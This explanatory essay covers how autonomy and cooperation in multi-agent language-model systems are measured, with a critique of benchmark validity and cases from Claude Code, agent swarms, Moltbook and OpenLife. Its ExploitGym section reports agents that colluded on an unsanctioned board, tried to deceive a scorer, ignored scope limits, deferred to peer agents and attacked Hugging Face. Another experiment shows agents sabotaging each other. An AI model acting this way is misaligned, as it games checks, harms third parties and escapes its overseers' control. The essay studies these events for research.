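In the crate puzzle, two robots should lift only if both of their bits are 1. Each bit alone provides 0.31 bits of information about whether to lift, and the two together provide 0.81. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two individual values, which is 0.31 here. Neither robot then has unique information, and synergy is 0.50. But the two bits are independent, so a researcher might reasonably set redundancy to zero, which reduces synergy to 0.19. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded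 in information decomposition*, acknowledge that the theory doesn't determine which definition to use, or what to count as the parts, the outcome and the timescale. They recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the results hold under different ones.

One of Riedl's tests uses the group's error V, the difference between its total and the target:

score = I(V now; V next) − the sum, over all agents, of I(agent's guess now; V next)

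A positive score means that the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate guesses do when their contributions are added up. Redundant information counts several times in that sum, so a group can have a negative score despite some synergy. Riedl also compares the results with shuffled data to check whether they depend on particular agents keeping their roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules, the second added a persona for each agent, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Average synergy was above zero under all three. The guesses of three agents together helped to predict the group's next error only under the third prompt. Success rates didn't differ significantly between the prompts, so the measure detected a change in coordination that the final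 results didn't show. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did, which suggests that groups do best when their members pursue the same goal in different ways.

The method is less suited to grading a particular team. Only about 3.5% of the individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, no more than expected by chance, so the evidence comes from combining many groups. Synergy also isn't the same as autonomy, because a designer could create it by assigning complementary roles, and in this experiment the agents' personas came from the prompt. Riedl notes that very simple systems can produce synergy too.

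Other researchers have tried to measure autonomy itself. *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* follows Bertschinger and colleagues in defining autonomy as the information that an agent's current state gives about its next state once the state of the environment is known. A device that only reacts to its surroundings scores zero, but a model that activated and released Bob on alternate turns, whatever was happening on the table, would score highly. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, compared candidate measures on simple simulated agents and reports that there is still no consensus on a rigorous definition. The comparison separates measures that reflect task demands from those that reflect an agent's internal structure. A staged test can't make this distinction from behaviour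 alone.

### Whether the score reflects the intended quality

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) distinguishes a measure's reliability (whether its results agree under the same conditions) from its construct validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to). Extra runs make a staged test more reliable, but they can't make its steps a valid measure of autonomy.

Tests of language models often lack evidence of validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. They recommend measuring the components of a complex ability separately and testing incidental skills, such as producing the right format, on their own.

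*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes several kinds of evidence that apply to staged tests. A test should cover all of the quality it claims to measure, but Tool-RoCo's cooperative tools cover only team membership. Its scores should predict performance in real use. They should also agree with other measures of the same quality, and not just follow a measure of something else.

Tool-RoCo does not clearly meet the last requirement. Across all tasks and settings, GPT-4o-mini earned 2 win marks, GPT-5-mini 3, GPT-4.1 6 and GPT-5 8. In centralised cooperation, the simplest setting, these models named a real tool in an average of 14%, 37%, 79% and 92% of their calls, respectively, which ranks them in the same order. With only four models the match could be a coincidence, but the win totals provide no evidence that the benchmark measures anything beyond general competence with tools.

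Model size can have a similar effect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) shows that the underlying abilities researchers extract from many benchmark scores with standard statistical methods are often stand-ins for model size. If larger models reach higher settings, that alone isn't evidence that they are more autonomous.

A test can also give credit for the wrong behaviour. Caban cites an audit in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of a benchmark's airline tasks. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* cites a study in which agents reached the correct result by breaking the required procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes. Running a staged test on simple programs that always, never or randomly activate a partner would reveal some of these flaws.

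### Why staged tests are still useful

Staged tests have practical advantages worth keeping. They can take as few resources to run as Tool-RoCo, and anyone can repeat them when a new model appears.

Changing the arrangement while keeping the task the same also helps locate failures. For example, GPT-4o-mini failed in Sort once it had to activate the robots itself, so a developer would know to look at recruitment. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-5's surprising recovery only because they ran all four settings. A tester can keep these benefits by reporting the result for each setting instead of a single grade.

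### A test with separate switches

A better test could use the packing job, with separate models for Alice and Bob. Alice starts active and Bob idle. The team has a fixed budget of tool calls, and an active robot uses one each turn even if it only waits, so there is a reason to release a partner that has nothing to do. The tester varies three things independently:

- **Information:** each model sees either its own side of the table or all of it.
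- **Talk:** active robots either can or can't exchange messages.
- **Control of membership:** either the models decide when Bob joins and leaves, or the software copies the timing from an earlier run of a randomly chosen version of the job.

Copying the timing keeps the average team size about the same, but recruitment no longer depends on need. A model that recruits only when it needs help should therefore do better when it controls recruitment, while one that always activates Bob at the start would do equally well either way.

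The job has three versions. In each one, Alice has a hook for dragging items closer, and the scene description includes the condition of Bob's gripper.

- **Help is necessary:** the loaf is too far away for Alice's hook, but Bob can reach it.
- **Help is unnecessary:** Alice can reach everything.
- **Help is useless:** Bob's gripper is jammed, but Alice can reach the loaf with the hook.

When the models control membership, the tester also varies the prompt. A neutral prompt lists the activation tool among the others, a second tells Alice to activate Bob, and a third says that every active robot costs money. The tester uses the direct instruction to check whether the model can recruit and the neutral prompt to check whether it is inclined to. A model that activates a jammed Bob only when told to is following instructions.

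The main score for recruitment is the activation rate when help is necessary minus the rate when help is useless. A model that activates Bob in 95% of the necessary cases and 90% of the useless ones scores 5 points. One with rates of 80% and 10% scores 70 points, despite activating Bob less often.

The design has 48 combinations, 36 in which the models control membership and 12 in which the software does. Running each combination 36 times would take 1,728 runs. If every run of one combination failed, the upper limit on its true success rate would be just under 10%. A comparison of model control under the neutral prompt with software control would use 432 runs on each side, more than the 388 that Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculated for detecting a 10-point difference. At Tool-RoCo's average cost per run, the whole test would cost about $800 per model, though long messages or an expensive model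 would raise that.

The tester should also run one combination twice to measure how much the results vary by chance, and test each model's use of tools with a single robot. If the success rate falls when each model sees only its own side of the table, but recovers when both see the whole table, the cause was missing information. The best evidence that a model exercises autonomy would be that, under the neutral prompt, it activates Bob when it needs help, leaves Bob idle in the other two versions, and succeeds more often with its own timing than with copied timing.

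## What agents do outside staged tests

In a staged test, the designer sets the task, the tools and each agent's authority before the run begins. Outside tests, users expand or withdraw agents' permissions during the work, some teams of agents run for days, and tens of thousands of agents with different owners post on one website. Some of these agents could probably act more autonomously than they do. One large group acted with far more autonomy than anyone had granted it.

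### Programmers and their coding agent

In its February 2026 study, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell back somewhat. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

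Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly. If better models were the only cause, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product would produce a steadier rise.

Something besides the models' ability was therefore probably keeping turns short, but this doesn't show how much more autonomy the models could have handled. Users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, so turn length could rise gradually even if ability jumped. Users would also intervene less if models made fewer mistakes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic compares its own figures with this estimate.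 But a model might do five hours of human work in 40 minutes, and Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable.

Turn length is also an awkward measure of autonomy, because a faster model finishes sooner and appears less autonomous. Experienced users gave Claude Code more permission than new users did, but they also interrupted it more often. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently stopped checking each step and supervised by watching for trouble instead.

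Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures more directly who decides. It covers about 400,000 interactive sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. For example, a user who asks for a page that lists overdue invoices makes a planning decision, and Claude makes an execution decision when it chooses which files to change. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

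Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average. It took about 16 when it made most of the planning decisions and eight when the user made most of the execution decisions. The user's expertise also seemed to matter, as experts' prompts led to about 12 actions and novices' to five. But much of that gap reflects other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the model family and several other factors, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the number of actions, or about 40% in all.

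Deciding whether to bring in a partner is a choice of approach, so it would probably count as planning. If so, the highest setting of a test like Tool-RoCo tests a kind of decision that people using Claude Code mostly make themselves. A low score there would matter less to them than to someone who leaves a team of agents running overnight.

The decision counts depend on a model's reading of the transcripts. They also leave out non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity. Agents probably make more of their own decisions in non-interactive use, so the counts may overstate human control across all use. The data end in April 2026 and don't cover the models now in use.

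### The team that proved Fermat's Last Theorem

Agents in directed teams get more freedom than most individual users give them. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Martin and colleagues' team of 1,000 agents reproduced this proof. Anthropic says one researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally gave the Claude agents high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon. According to the company's technical write-up, people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

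The agents decided which intermediate theorems they needed, wrote the statements, checked one another's statements and proved them. They proved 30,300 theorems in 11 days, and the final proof uses 29,500 of them.

Several earlier attempts had failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of theorem statements and how they depend on one another. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, describes the map as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, on which people and agents can work in parallel.

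Suppose theorem C follows from theorems A and B. One agent can prove C assuming A and B, while two others prove A and B. None of them has to read the others' work or ask about their progress, because each theorem's statement specifies exactly what must be proved, and Lean rejects any proof that doesn't establish it. The pairs of programming agents in CooperBench had no such check until the final tests.

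The change of platform wasn't a controlled experiment, because Prove2Me also made Lean run faster and let agents search for existing theorems by description. Either feature could account for some of the improvement. But a shared map should prevent the failure that Anthropic describes, and the result agrees with Dochkina's finding that agents do well when they can build on finished work. The proof doesn't show how the same agents would have managed if they had also had to devise the map.

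### Swarms with a loose brief

Anthropic gave other teams much less structure. In one experiment, it gave 45 agents the same prompt to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. They had a shared forum and could search wherever they liked. Anthropic compared them with independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code. Both groups ran on Claude Mythos Preview.

The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about ten flaws per million tokens. The independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about three per million. However, roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the main directories that the independent agents were told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

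Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore have come from permission to look elsewhere, which Anthropic could have given to a single agent. The agents organised themselves to some extent, building their own tools and specialising in different kinds of flaw. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the swarm at least searched differently.

In a second experiment, swarms of up to 80 agents each had 12 hours to build a fantasy game. Anthropic tried three prompts. The first told the agents to form teams, the second specified which teams to form, and the third made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference, although a staged test would treat the three as different settings. All the games were bad, so any benefit from a better arrangement would have been hard to detect in them.

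The agents' records were more informative than the games. In swarms of 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but merged few of them, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their changes, but mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents merged a high proportion of their changes and also had a substantial amount of shared code. A tester who counted only merged changes would have rated agents as highly cooperative when they were largely avoiding one another.

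### Traffic on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. It opened on 28 January 2026. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which describes a public record of the site, reports that over a million agents registered in the first week. The agents' owners run them on their own machines, choose the underlying model and write the instructions. Nobody gives the agents a common task, so Moltbook might seem to be the purest case of self-organisation.

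The number of registered agents is a poor guide to how many are active. After removing posts that were repeated more than 1,000 times, *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) counts 38,830 agents that had posted by 8 February and 18,285 that had commented. Fewer than one in 25 registered agents had written a post that remained in the data. The study also found no lasting leaders, meaning agents that stayed at the centre of the network from day to day.

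Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, looked for actual joint work in the same archive. Their data run to 20 February and contain 2.73 million interactions among 90,704 active agents. A single low-activity group accounted for 93.5% of the agents. They classed a technical discussion as collaborative if it had at least three agents, five comments and a technical keyword, and lasted at least 30 minutes. Only 164 of the 60,045 technical discussions (about one in 366) qualified.

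They then scored each collaborative discussion from 0 to 1:

- 0.30 for containing code
- 0.30 for the quality of the comments, judged by their length and how positive their wording was
- 0.20 for including tests of the code
- 0.20 for code that Python can parse

A score of 0.5 counted as success, and about 11 of the discussions (6.7%) reached it. Collaborative discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower than similar threads by single agents.

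The rarity of sustained technical discussion is fairly good evidence that most of the traffic wasn't joint work. The success rate is weaker evidence. A discussion without code can apparently score no more than 0.30, so agents that worked out a sound design in words would still fail. Yee and Koh acknowledge that long discussions with many participants may concern harder problems. They also compared each collaborative discussion with an average of up to five single-agent threads. Averages vary less than individual scores, which makes the gap look larger in standard deviations.

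Agents running on the same model often produce the same words without copying each other, which can also look like coordination. In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents together, and 18 of them named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". To track how information spread, Yee and Koh counted a "cascade" whenever posts by at least two agents shared a phrase of two or more words, and they found 10,323. The Moltbook archive doesn't record which model each agent uses, so researchers can't easily tell whether agents copied each other or used the same words because they run on the same model.

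The archive also lacks the owners' private instructions to their agents. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that the agents' activity followed a daily rhythm matching their owners' time zones. An agent that posts when its owner is awake may be carrying out a request, or it may run on a laptop that the owner closes at night. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) leaves open whether agents on the site superficially imitate human conversation or have a different kind of social behaviour. In either case, the number of comments is weak evidence of cooperation.

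### Six agents without an assigned task

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) followed a much smaller group more closely, running six agents for about twelve weeks without giving them a task. Each agent had a monthly budget for calls to its language model and would "die" if it spent everything. The agents could use online services, write to each other and to people, and edit the files that described their own character and policies.

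The researchers created the agents' accounts, fixed failures and made technical changes the agents asked for, but didn't direct their daily activity. They kept the agents' session logs, memories, conversations, budgets and code changes, a far richer record than Moltbook's public posts.

One episode shows how the researchers and the agents shared control. The software originally woke the first agent every five minutes, and the agent used most of its daily budget waking up at night and going back to sleep. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval. The agent then named itself sami and rewrote the file describing its character around a greeting to the next version of itself to wake up. The agents could later set the interval themselves.

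Masumori and colleagues report that over the twelve weeks the agents shifted from reacting to events towards spontaneous activity. It is hard to say how much of that activity the agents initiated, because a timer wakes them even when nobody has written to them. One background process then suggests what an agent could do, another prompts it with a reflective question, and a third proposes changes to its description of itself. Masumori and colleagues treat these processes as parts of the agent, so an action that follows from a suggestion counts as the agent's own. But the designers wrote the processes, which matters if the aim is to measure independence from the designer's script.

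The designers also removed default instructions that discouraged self-preservation and that kept the agent silent unless someone addressed it. An agent that speaks up more often after such a change may be doing so because it is now allowed to, not because it has developed new initiative. The software also kept changing during the run, and the agents could find out that they were in an experiment. Masumori and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, not a controlled experiment. It is good evidence that agents can keep going for weeks with human help, but it does not measure how autonomous they became.

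### An organisation that nobody assigned

The clearest case of self-organisation occurred among agents that were meant to work in isolation. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of cybersecurity tasks, and gave each agent its own task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

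About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as a prototype not intended for release. Most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many ExploitGym tasks could not be solved by the permitted method, and the agents that started using the board usually had one of these tasks. They shared the goal of getting a passing score anyway. They believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and reject an obvious cheat, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked and deceive it. The group spent several days on this, although OpenAI's set-up had no such check.

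Within that misguided project, the agents made many of the decisions that staged tests try to elicit:

- **Choosing a successor.** The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger remaining budget.
- **Dividing the work.** The newcomer complained of duplicated effort and sent hundreds of assignments, often to agents that delegated parts of them further. METR estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.
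- **Recruiting for a purpose.** Some experiments could end an agent's run or make it fail its own task. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had less to lose.
- **Managing shared resources.** The agents named owners for shared files and used words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from acting.

In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. A teammate had a copy but hesitated to restore it, because the team had agreed that only the owner would write to that location. The teammate looked up what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, waited for objections and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate.

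Conventions also developed as the agents worked. On 9 July, one agent created a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent, apparently unaware of the first, had the same idea because the main board had become too crowded. Other agents copied the idea, and the investigators counted 19,504 messages up to 13 July that used mailboxes.

Cooperation also broke down. One agent announced a risky step and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Others ignored holds or overwrote shared work. An agent that had promised to take part in a damaging experiment tried to put it off for two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its word. Khatua and colleagues found that programming agents often failed to keep their promises, but in this case a peer noticed in time.

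Several coordinators emerged among hundreds of agents with no appointed leader, and gained followers by posting useful plans. This arrangement doesn't fit neatly on a scale from central control to equality. In a staged test, a group with such strong coordinators might look like a step back towards control by a single orchestrator, even though the agents had built the hierarchy themselves.

### Why they joined

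METR had AI agents analyse the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
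| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main motive was to learn about the scorer or get access to it. Only a quarter mentioned an assignment, so most seem to have joined because the attack looked useful. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of scope, and a few raised ethical objections, but this rarely stopped them. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

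The agents' willingness to make sacrifices is harder to interpret. Some wrote that they were acting for their peers, and one reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." But many of the volunteers believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a forbidden answer, so they had little to lose by giving up their runs. The agents' reasoning includes concern for others, deference to a coordinator and simple calculation, any of which could lead to the same act.

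The evidence is unusually detailed. METR had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and it traced well over 95% of a sample of messages to agents in that set. But there was so much material that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read it. They warn that the AI readers made errors and may have exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the activity was. The investigators also had no time to check the motives in the table closely.

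The record also doesn't establish where the cooperative behaviour came from. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which may explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. The 1,200 agents were also a small minority of those OpenAI launched. OpenAI chose which transcripts to share, mostly by searching for agents that had used the board, so the figures can't show how often an agent in the same position would have ignored it.

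The question for users of Claude Code was whether agents exercise all the autonomy they could handle, but these agents exercised autonomy that nobody had granted. Each had permission to attack one program, and they decided on their own to form a group, choose its goals and attack someone else.

### Cooperation that isn't on the menu

ExploitGym tested individual ability and had no measure of cooperation. Tool-RoCo's measures wouldn't have helped, because ExploitGym offered no tool for activating or deactivating another agent. The cooperative tool ratio would have been zero even though 1,200 agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

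The same thing can happen on a small scale in the packing job. Suppose Alice can't activate Bob or send messages, but notices that Bob keeps failing to reach the tin and moves it to Bob's side of the table. The log records a PICK and a PLACE, which count as ordinary work, so Alice's help lowers the cooperative tool ratio. A test that offers cooperation as a fixed list of actions can count only the forms of cooperation its designer thought of.

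Expanding the list of cooperative tools isn't a complete solution. If the designer had included "comment", nearly everything on Moltbook would have counted as cooperation. A fixed list can therefore give a score of zero to an organised group and a very high score to a crowd of agents that don't engage with what the others say.

Unexpected cooperation also distorts the results of tests that aren't about cooperation. A tester who runs 1,000 agents separately normally treats the results as 1,000 independent measurements of one model. If the agents share answers, one agent's discovery can produce hundreds of successes. The score then reflects the group's performance, and the usual error bars are far too narrow.

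A tester can look for unforeseen cooperation by comparing runs in which the agents share an environment with runs in which each agent has its own copy. If the agents act differently when they share the environment, they are influencing one another, even if the log contains no cooperative call. The tester can then read the transcripts to see whether the influence was help, interference or accident. The separate runs also show how similarly agents act without any contact, as the 18 identical branch names did.

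Another way to avoid a fixed menu is to score how a situation ends instead of which tools the agents used. Anthropic did this in an experiment based on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. They had no designated way to negotiate. The agents typically began by sabotaging one another's work. Some then left apologies and explanations in files or in notes attached to their changes, and agreed to stop.

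Anthropic sorted the runs by whether they ended by force, with all but one agent giving up, in a truce or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of the 120 runs ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Sorting by outcome can credit a truce that agents reached in a way nobody had planned for, but it can also hide how they reached it. In some Mythos 5 runs, one agent locked the others out and later let them back in to make peace.
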